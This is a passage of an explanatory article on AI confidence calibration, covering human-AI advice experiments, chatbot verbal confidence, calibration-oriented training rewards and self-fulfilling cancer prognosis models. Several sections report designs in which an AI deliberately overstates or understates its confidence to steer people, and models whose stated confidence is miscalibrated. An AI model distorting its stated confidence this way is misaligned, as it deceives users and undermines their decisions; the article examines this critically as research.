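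Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured success by how often the final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. When the first guess was wrong, people who saw fair or exaggerated cards succeeded at least 15 percentage points more often than people who saw misleading cards. When the first guess was right, they did one or two points worse. Realigning the AI raised the success rate by about two points in both kinds of round, though the evidence was strong only for rounds where the first guess was right.

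The 15-point difference is less informative than it looks. The theorem limits how well people can do if they trust higher confidence more, but in this game the limit was almost the same in every group, so the difference came mostly from how people used the advice. The groups also saw different evidence. Misleading cards tended to push people's first guess towards the AI's answer, so the AI contradicted them less often and had fewer chances to correct them.

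Comparing the two groups with misleading cards is a fairer test, because only the AI's numbers differed between them. The gain there was two points. Even this may not be due to alignment alone, because the realigned numbers take the person's own confidence into account and so contain more information than the originals. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from a more thorough realignment, with finer ranges or more data.

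### Learning when to trust the AI

Twenty-four rounds is not much time to learn when an adviser is right. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines whether alignment makes this easier. If a person has four levels of confidence and the AI has ten, there are 40 combinations, and without alignment the person may have to learn separately what to do in each. With alignment, the best rule for each level of the person's own confidence is to act whenever the AI's confidence is above a single cut-off, so there are only four cut-offs to learn.

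They made this precise using *regret*, the total payoff a learner loses by not knowing the best rule from the start. With T decisions, H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, no learning method can in general guarantee an expected regret below the order of √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, their algorithm achieves the order of √(H × T × log T), so adding levels of AI confidence no longer makes learning harder.

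Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Except on the income task, algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated each combination separately, even with the misleading cards. For a cut-off to work, the event only has to become more likely as the AI's confidence rises, at each level of the person's own confidence. This was roughly true on every task but the income one.

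These results concern algorithms, which received the outcome after every decision, but people often don't learn the outcome of theirs. A bank, for instance, never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

Some evidence suggests that people, too, find it hard to learn that higher confidence can mean a lower chance. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer was right, based on its stated confidence alone. After each round, participants learned whether they had judged correctly. For one group, the AI was more often right when its confidence was low. That group's accuracy rose from 42% in the first ten rounds to 69% in the last ten, while a group with normal confidence values reached 86%. In the reversed group, 44% of people had still not learned to use the numbers by the later rounds. This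 fits the theorem's assumption that people expect higher confidence to mean a higher chance.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

The data on paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes came from earlier work at Stanford University. There, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou had used the same four tasks to test whether people would do better if the AI exaggerated its confidence (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, 2022).

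Participants answered each question by moving a pointer along a scale between two answers, placing it closer to an answer the more confident they were in it. They then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move the pointer again. The "AI" was really an average of answers that earlier participants had given without help. It was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time.

In the initial data, people changed their answer only about half the time after seeing the advice, so Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled their behaviour in two stages. The *activation* stage predicts whether the person will move the pointer, and the *integration* stage predicts how far. They trained a small neural network for each stage. Its inputs included the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agreed, and details such as age and sex.

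They then searched for the way of displaying the advice that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. If p is the original probability, let A be its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is positive above 50% and negative below. The display uses new log-odds:

A′ = sign(A) × (α|A| + β)

Here α scales the confidence and β adds a fixed amount to it. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the advice unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, advice at 60% becomes 80%, and the recommended answer is never shown with less than 73% confidence. The sign term keeps the recommendation the same. The search settled on a large β, so even advice that barely favoured one answer looked fairly confident, which helps if people would otherwise ignore hesitant advice.

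Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly gave each person either the original or the overstated advice. Overstated advice led to more accurate and more confident final answers on nearly all the tasks. They then applied the same transformation, without refitting it, to advice for people in the United Kingdom. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the overstated advice on paintings and 1.7 points higher on cities. The individual figures are rough because each task had only 50 people, but the gain in accuracy was statistically significant when they combined the data from the two countries.

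The advice was much better than the people receiving it:

| Task | People without advice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% |

A person who copied the advice on paintings would have gained 26 points on average. Almost anything that made people defer more would have helped, and the gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice most outperformed participants' own judgments. Participants had been told that the advice was about 80% accurate, which was too low for those two tasks, so some of the exaggeration may have made up for that.

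People are reluctant to defer in other tasks too. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on the rating scale, cut the odds that they would accept a conflicting answer from the AI by about 42%.

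But exaggerated confidence also gives bad advice more weight. Vodrahalli and colleagues' activation model predicted that people would be most likely to move the pointer when the advice was confident and wrong. The study did not test experts, such as doctors making clinical decisions, who may have knowledge the AI lacks. *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, the university's account of the study, also cautions that the benefit appears only under certain conditions.

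### When the AI is barely better than the person

An experiment with a less capable AI had the opposite result. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked people to say which of three American cities a photograph showed. People were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

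They ran two experiments with 126 participants each. In one, participants had no help in judging the AI. In the other, Li and colleagues told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. Advice raised accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| AI's average confidence | Participants without help | Participants told about the AI |
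|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (overstated) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The calibrated AI was the most useful in both experiments. Without help, people with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong advice than people with the calibrated AI did (41% against 28%), and only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

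When Li and colleagues told people about the overconfidence, 74% recognised it. They followed wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often, so their final accuracy hardly improved. They also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. Most people didn't manage to make a precise correction, such as subtracting ten points from the stated confidence and otherwise using the AI as normal.

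These results conflict with the Stanford results less than they seem to. On paintings, the AI was 26 points more accurate than people, so deferring to it was nearly always the better choice. On the city photographs in this experiment, it was only five points ahead, so people had to choose carefully when to follow it, and exaggerated confidence makes that harder. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted their exaggeration to people's behaviour, while Li and colleagues raised average confidence by ten points.

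### Deception and what happens when people notice

Overstating confidence is open to the objection that it is dishonest, and Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead people. They reply that they meant to show that designers should take account of how people respond to advice, not to propose a method for practical use. They also compare the exaggeration to a nudge. People are poor at interpreting probabilities, so somebody who sees "70%" may give it too little weight, and a higher number could correct for that. Later in the paper, they are more open to using the method, provided that the designer has an accurate model of the users.

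The nudge argument is strongest when a person only has to pick the likelier answer, as in the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, where the transformation could never move advice across the 50% line. It is much weaker for someone with a different threshold. Suppose the antibiotic costs 3 units instead of 5, so that treatment is worthwhile when the chance of a bacterial infection is above 30%. With α = 1 and β = 1, the doctor's screen would show 17% for a patient whose chance is 35%. If she took that number at face value, she would wrongly withhold treatment. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a designer could fit the transformation to a different loss when mistakes are serious, but a single transformation can't suit doctors with different thresholds.

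Li and colleagues also worry about motives, because an adviser that adjusts its confidence to people's trust could steer them into choices that harm them. They ask whether rules should forbid the practice altogether or allow it when the purpose is to improve decisions, and leave the question open.

Another objection is that people will learn to discount the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that behaviour stays the same, and left adaptation to future research. Li and Steyvers's experiment suggests that people can adapt quickly. Besides the group with reversed confidence, it included a group whose AI overstated its confidence, so that an answer was more likely right than wrong only if the AI's confidence was above 75%. These participants judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, about the same as people with a normal AI. A group with an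 underconfident AI reached 88%.

This setting was favourable for learning because participants got feedback after every round, and the confidence values separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect judge could have scored 97%. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions, and Li and colleagues gave none to the participants who mostly failed to notice the overconfidence. Exaggerated confidence is therefore likely to last longest where people can't check the advice, which is also where they are least able to catch its mistakes.

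People's ability to adapt also weakens the case against miscalibration. With regular feedback, people can learn to use an overconfident AI almost as well as a calibrated one. Li and Steyvers suggest that designers might then accept some miscalibration and put more effort into helping people work with the AI.

### Understating confidence to teach

The best distortion also depends on what the advice is for. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 beginners judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. They made 100 judgments with feedback, practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged 120 cells without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human judgments. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and a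 third saw only the AI's answers.

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's own calibration. The group that saw them reduced its calibration error, measured as a component of the Brier score, from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other two groups hardly changed. Beginners tend to be overconfident, and an AI that is right 94% of the time must give probabilities close to 0% or 100% to be calibrated. Showing people these probabilities is much like telling them the answer, which earlier research had found to be a poor way to teach calibration. The cautious probabilities seem to have taught people mainly to be less extreme, since they became no better than the other groups at telling the two kinds of cell apart.

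Research on the same question has led to opposite recommendations. People answered better when a superior AI overstated its confidence while advising them, but they judged their own accuracy better after the AI had gone if it had understated its confidence. A designer could not get both benefits from one distorted number.

### Realigning or distorting

Realigning and distorting both change the AI's number to suit the person who will read it. A realigned number is still a true frequency, because the event happens that often among cases with the same stated number and the same level of human confidence. People who find out how it works have no reason to discount it, and it is as useful to a doctor with a 30% threshold as to one with a 50% threshold. A distorted number can help only while people respond to it as the designer expected.

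No experiment has yet compared distortion and realignment on the same task, so their measured gains are hard to compare. Distortion produced a gain of 8.5 points on paintings in the United Kingdom, while realignment produced a gain of two points in the card game. But participants in the card game had much less to gain from an adviser. They had seen 21 cards, and the AI's number was about as informative as seeing 13, whereas participants in the painting task could date only 64% of the paintings correctly.

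A middle way is to keep the model calibrated but adjust the probabilities it shows people, to correct for known quirks in how they read them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) did this using prospect theory, an account of how people depart from expected-value reasoning under risk, and found that people made better decisions. The deception objection still applies if people believe the corrected numbers are the AI's real estimates.

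Realignment is difficult in practice because the AI needs to know how confident the person is before it gives its own number, and the designer needs enough past cases at every level of confidence to calibrate each one. People's confidence may also change as they use the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that working with an AI moved people's confidence in themselves towards the AI's, which also changed how well calibrated they were. A realignment based on doctors who had never used the system could therefore become out of date once they started using it, and the designer would have to collect their opinions and calibrate again.

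## Chatbots that state how sure they are

The AI advisers in those experiments showed their confidence as a number or as a mark on a scale. A chatbot usually answers in prose, so the reader has to judge from the wording how much to trust it. The chatbot's accuracy, the confidence it expresses and the reader's confidence in the answer can therefore all differ.

Suppose a chatbot answers a hundred questions about drug side effects and gets 60 right. It states 90% confidence every time, but its readers have learned to subtract 15 points, so they are 75% sure of each answer. The developer then calibrates the chatbot, so it states 60% instead. If readers still subtract 15 points, they will be only 45% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time. Anyone who follows advice only when they think it is more likely right than wrong will then ignore all hundred answers.

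### What readers make of an answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which users never see. Internal confidence is an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, based on the probabilities the model gives to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) as it writes. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions with a wide spread of internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

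The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. This table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Model's internal probabilities | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
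| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information that the prose did not convey. On the exam questions, readers also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models open each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length, from a full explanation to a single sentence with no reasons. Readers adjusted their confidence to the wording, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence). A developer could therefore increase readers' trust in a chatbot just by making its explanations longer.

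To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers looked only at cases where it already did. In those cases readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, but they did no better when they had to answer the exam questions themselves. Most had no expertise in the subjects. Across the exam experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is little help to someone who must choose one of four options and has no better idea. The warning would be more useful to someone who could call a pharmacist, but the experiment had no such option.

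### Labels, percentages and coloured words

A chatbot could also show its confidence separately, next to the answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this on 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of one exchange about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol five times the correct one. Depending on the group, participants saw a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, links to sources, or nothing extra.

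The displays made little difference. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected their trust. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similarly small effect. People rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it wasn't.

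Li and Steyvers's participants learned over 50 rounds how reliable the labels were, but Warren and colleagues showed each person only one answer, so nobody could learn this. Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest a deeper problem, which is that people disagree about what a percentage means. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. If people read "85%" so differently, no single number will be calibrated for all of them.

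A single score also hides the fact that a chatbot's answer may contain several claims, some much shakier than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried showing uncertainty in more detail. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions each, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before choosing between two options. One group saw no uncertainty, and the other three each saw a different display:

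| Display | Agreed with the AI | Accepted its wrong answers | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 52% | 65% |
| Colour on the uncertain words | 73% | 57% | 65% |

Coloured words made people agree with the AI more, by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. None of the displays helped people catch more errors.

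Coloured words may have had their effect because the colours came from token probabilities, which measure how predictable the wording is. A false sentence can consist almost entirely of predictable words, and seeing few of them marked may reassure a reader. The other two displays used percentages that the model generated when prompted. The displays therefore differed in the source of their numbers as well as in their appearance (a bar, a diagram and shading), so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues also chose questions without regard to how accurate the uncertainty scores were. They suspect that the model was often overconfident, in which case even an ideal display would not have exposed its mistakes.

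### What the stated number tracks

Some models' confidence ratings are almost useless. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on a thousand trivia questions. The model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, but only 57% of them were right.

Larger models vary their ratings more. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) investigated what this variation means by having eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings were better at predicting whether a model would give its answer than whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC.

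That gap could arise even if a model's rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer rated below some cut-off, the ratings would predict its choices perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore tested whether the ratings also contained something unrelated to correctness. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did, so Kumaran removed from each rating whatever the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would give the answer (median AUC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (AUC 0.49). If the remainder were extra evidence that an answer was right, it should have predicted both.

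This test is less conclusive for the four models that reasoned before answering, because the probability of the final answer is a poor measure of uncertainty earlier in the reasoning. For these models, the stated ratings often predicted correctness better than that probability did. But the ratings predicted the models' choices even better than they predicted correctness.

In the earlier paper *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that a model forms its confidence while it answers and retrieves it when asked. They also found that the ratings contain information beyond the token probabilities, and took this as a sign that the model evaluates its answer more fully. Kumaran's later result suggests that much of this extra information concerns whether the model will go on to give the answer. Users who see only the answers a model was ready to give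 should therefore expect high ratings on most of them, including the wrong ones.

### Raising the price of a mistake

A sensible adviser should need more confidence before answering when a mistake would do more harm. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling models how they would score their answers. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. If c is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

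c − (1 − c)λ

which is positive when c > λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1 point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it is 99%.

Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering nearly everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, it made the right choice about whether to answer, given its stated confidence, on only 26% of the questions. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

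A simple program could apply the rule for the models by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found that this would have improved the scores of all ten models on the exam, but every model would still have scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The models' failure to act on their confidence was only part of the problem on this exam, because their confidence ratings were also far too high, with an average calibration error of between 47 and 85 percentage points.

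Stated confidence predicts whether a model will give an answer, yet models ignore it as the stakes rise. These findings could both hold if a model has a roughly fixed cut-off. It would be more likely to give answers it is confident in, but it wouldn't raise the cut-off when mistakes become more serious. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a drug dose therefore can't assume that it would have withheld an answer if the risk of harm were too great. She needs a reliable confidence figure so that she can set her own cut-off, as the doctor did with the antibiotic.

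### Training the number

Developers say they want chatbots to be honest about uncertainty. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the document that guides how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions among the ways to reduce the impact of errors. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. OpenAI now tests how well its models follow the document.

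Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, and the content of that constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, according to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists being calibrated among the kinds of honesty expected of Claude.

One way to pursue this goal is to change what a model earns during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a guess can only help, so, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, training encourages models to guess when uncertain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes a reward that also includes the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

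reward = y − (q − y)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

The examples used in training matter too. Cacioli tried to teach the small Gemma model to state how often it got a question right over ten attempts. The first training set left out the questions it usually got wrong, so nearly all the examples had high confidence, and the ratings became even less informative. An exploratory second run included those questions and raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.77. But the model then rated its confidence in almost every answer at either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell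 by 7.5 percentage points.

### Training the reader's forecast

These methods bring a model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy, but they don't account for the reader. An older method, from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), bases the model's reward on the reader's forecasts. After reading the model's text z, the reader faces a question x and makes a forecast f(x, z), which gives a probability to each possible answer. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for this reader if her forecasts are calibrated, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

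Training starts from trivia questions with known answers and goes as follows:

1. A language model turns each question into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about" the subject.
2. The model in training writes many paragraphs in response. Another model merges them into one and attaches a confidence to each claim according to how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, the summary is 90% confident in that band.
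3. The model in training learns to write such summaries directly.
4. It then writes a new paragraph. A simulated reader, which is also a language model, picks out the possible answers to the original question and gives each a probability.
5. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the simulated reader gave to the true answer. Training adjusts the model to earn more, with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned in step 3, and returns to step 4.

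Suppose a medical chatbot's evidence gives condition A a 60% chance and condition B a 40% chance, and its reward is the natural log of the probability the reader ends up giving the true condition. If the chatbot writes that the patient has A, and the reader becomes 99% sure of it, the average reward is 0.6 ln 0.99 + 0.4 ln 0.01, or −1.85. If it writes "60% A, 40% B" and the reader takes that literally, the average reward is −0.67, the best possible. Another reader might see "60%" and become 80% sure, which gives an average reward of −0.78. The chatbot could get a higher average reward by writing a lower number that left this reader 60% sure.

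So the stated number becomes a means of giving the reader an accurate belief about the odds. In principle, the model could distort the number to do this, which would be the same kind of distortion as the overstated advice in the Stanford experiments but with a different aim. Band and colleagues' simulated reader often only had to find the percentages in the text, so it probably gave the model little reason to learn to distort them.

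The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and compared it with a version trained only to be factually correct. Readers of the linguistically calibrated text made much better calibrated forecasts that were at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers, although no humans took part in the training loop. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions, and to biographies, a task the model had not been trained on. Its readers were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4, a far more accurate model.

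### What the reader does next

Band and colleagues would ideally have trained the model on how people's decisions turned out. But it is hard to trace how what somebody learned from a text affected a later choice and its result, so they trained the model on people's forecasts instead. To connect forecasts to decisions, they relied on the proof by Zhao and colleagues that calibrated forecasts let people work out the expected loss from each action.

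That proof covers people who act on the forecast alone, and Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore anything they already knew. This leaves out cases where a calibrated number conflicts with a person's own opinion, which the card game was designed to test.

There is little evidence about how people use a chatbot's stated confidence when making real decisions. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, 77% about legal matters and 72% about financial planning. But their experiment measured only opinions of the chatbot. Participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study answered factual questions about illnesses that weren't their own. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) looks at risk warnings for people who use chatbots for health information, but its outcomes are trust and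 people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users type next but reveal little about what they believe or later decide.

Band and colleagues also assume, as a formal condition of linguistic calibration, that given the question x, the true answer does not depend on the text z. McCarthy made the same assumption about the weatherman, and it is safe for trivia and for a diagnosis. But suppose someone asks a chatbot whether her back pain will be gone in three months. Among people like her, 80% recover if they do daily exercises and 60% if they don't, and nearly everyone in the chatbot's data did them. The chatbot tells her that she has an 80% chance of recovery. Reassured, she skips the exercises, and her chance falls to 60%. Band and colleagues' training loop could not detect such an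 effect, because the answer to every question was recorded before the model wrote anything.

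## A cancer prognosis model that stays accurate while patients do worse

The forecast that reassured the woman with back pain became too optimistic when she skipped her exercises, and anyone who followed up enough such patients would notice the error. But other forecasts harm the people they describe and then score higher on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how this could happen with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer.

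In their hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all of these patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to limit it to those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy. The hospital now withholds treatment from the patients it would help and continues to treat patients who get only the side effects.

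### Twenty more deaths and a better score

Suppose there are 200 patients, half with slow-growing tumours and half with fast-growing ones. When the hospital gives everyone radiotherapy, 30% of the slow group and 60% of the fast group die within six months. A model trained on these patients gives those two numbers as its forecasts, so it is calibrated. The hospital then withholds radiotherapy from anyone whose forecast risk of death is above 50%, and the fast group's risk rises to 80%.

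| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the slow group | 30 | 30 |
| Deaths in the fast group | 60 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.205 |

With only two forecast values, the AUC is the average of the share of the dead who had the higher forecast and the share of the survivors who had the lower one. These shares were 60 out of 90 and 70 out of 110 when the hospital treated everyone, and 80 out of 110 and 70 out of 90 afterwards. All the extra deaths were in the group that already had the higher forecast, so the forecast now separates the dead from the survivors better.

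The Brier score improves too, even though the 60% forecast is now 20 points too low. That error adds 0.04 to the fast group's score, but outcomes are more predictable at a risk of 80% than at 60%, so the q(1 − q) part of the score falls from 0.24 to 0.16. A hospital that watched only the AUC and the Brier score would conclude that the model was working better than expected, while a calibration check would show that something had changed.

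### When harm and good discrimination go together

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define the problem for a model m that gives each patient a probability of some outcome Y. The hospital treats a patient if the forecast is above a threshold λ. They call the pair (m, λ) *self-fulfilling* if

AUC under the new policy ≥ AUC under the old policy

The model is *harmful* for a group of patients if their outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. If Y = 1 means survival, for instance, it is harmful for group x when

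P(Y = 1 | x, new policy) < P(Y = 1 | x, old policy)

A *harmful self-fulfilling prophecy* meets both definitions.

Their results cover a simple setting with two groups of patients and a treatment that is either given or not. The hospital treated everyone or no one before it used the model, and now it treats exactly one of the groups. The mix of patients stays the same, and each group always includes some patients who have the outcome and some who don't.

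In this setting, a model harms a group only if it leads the hospital to stop giving them a treatment that helped or start giving them one that hurts. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now withholds an effective treatment from the group with the worse forecast, the model is both harmful and self-fulfilling, however well or badly it originally ranked patients.

For two groups of equal size, the proof is short. Let a be the risk of death in the group with the better forecast and b the risk in the other group. Then

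AUC = ½ × [b/(a + b) + (1 − a)/(2 − a − b)]

The hospital treats the better group as before, so a stays the same. Withholding an effective treatment from the other group raises b, which raises both fractions.

Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
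|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this as a way to find out whether a model did harm after a hospital has used it without proper testing. They don't recommend it as a routine check for new models.

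Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects. They found harmful self-fulfilling prophecies even without extreme treatment effects, and when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

The definition of harm counts only the outcome that the model predicts. A dying patient might reasonably accept a shorter life with fewer side effects, but the definition wouldn't count that as a benefit. This doesn't excuse the hospital in the radiotherapy example, because it could have spared the slow group the side effects without causing any deaths.

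Doctors do sometimes ration treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to help doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, for whom they expect treatment to be futile. The study's evidence consists of proofs and simulations, and it doesn't show that the score has harmed anybody. The models the researchers worry about may also still be rare in some health systems. When the study came out in April 2025, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that such models were not widely used in Britain's National Health Service.

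### Why a useful forecast loses its calibration

The calibration check detected the change in the radiotherapy example, but a hospital that requires models to stay calibrated after doctors start using them may reject models that help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that in their setting this requirement would rule out every model that improved the predicted outcome.

Take a model that is calibrated on patients treated under the old policy, and a new policy that treats one group but not the other. The model is still calibrated under the new policy if and only if, for each group, either the treatment is the same as before or it makes no difference to the outcome. The proof goes as follows:

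1. The new policy depends only on the forecast, and it treats the two groups differently. They must therefore have different forecasts, so each forecast value belongs to a single group.
2. The model was calibrated before, so each group's forecast equals its risk under the old policy.
3. If the model is calibrated afterwards, the same forecast also equals the group's risk under the new policy.
4. Each group's risk is therefore the same under both policies.
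5. Write π(x) = 1 if a policy treats group x and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the group's risk is (π_new(x) − π_old(x)) × (risk with treatment − risk without it). This is zero only if the group's treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect.

Conversely, if one of those two factors is zero for each group, no risk has changed and the forecasts are still right.

The argument holds only if calibration is exact in both periods and the forecasts stay the same, so it doesn't apply to a model that the hospital has retrained. Nothing else can change the risks with or without treatment either. If a better drug arrived in the same year and saved as many patients in the fast group as died because of the model, the forecasts would still look right.

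Step 1 also fails if a forecast covers several kinds of patient. Withholding a treatment might then kill some patients with a 60% forecast and save others, leaving the average at 60%. But a weaker conclusion still holds. If the model is calibrated in both periods, the number of deaths at each forecast value matches the forecast. So if the same number of patients get each forecast in both periods, total deaths can't have changed, and the model has saved no lives on balance.

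A model that stays calibrated can be useful for treatment decisions, contrary to what van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude, because a treatment can matter to patients without affecting the predicted outcome. If the hospital had withheld radiotherapy from the slow group instead, thirty of those patients would still have died and the model would have stayed calibrated, but a hundred people would have avoided the side effects.

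### Alerts that defeat themselves

A model can also lose its calibration because its predictions help patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of an alert that a patient is likely to go into septic shock within six hours. Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors respond to the alert with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure doesn't drop.

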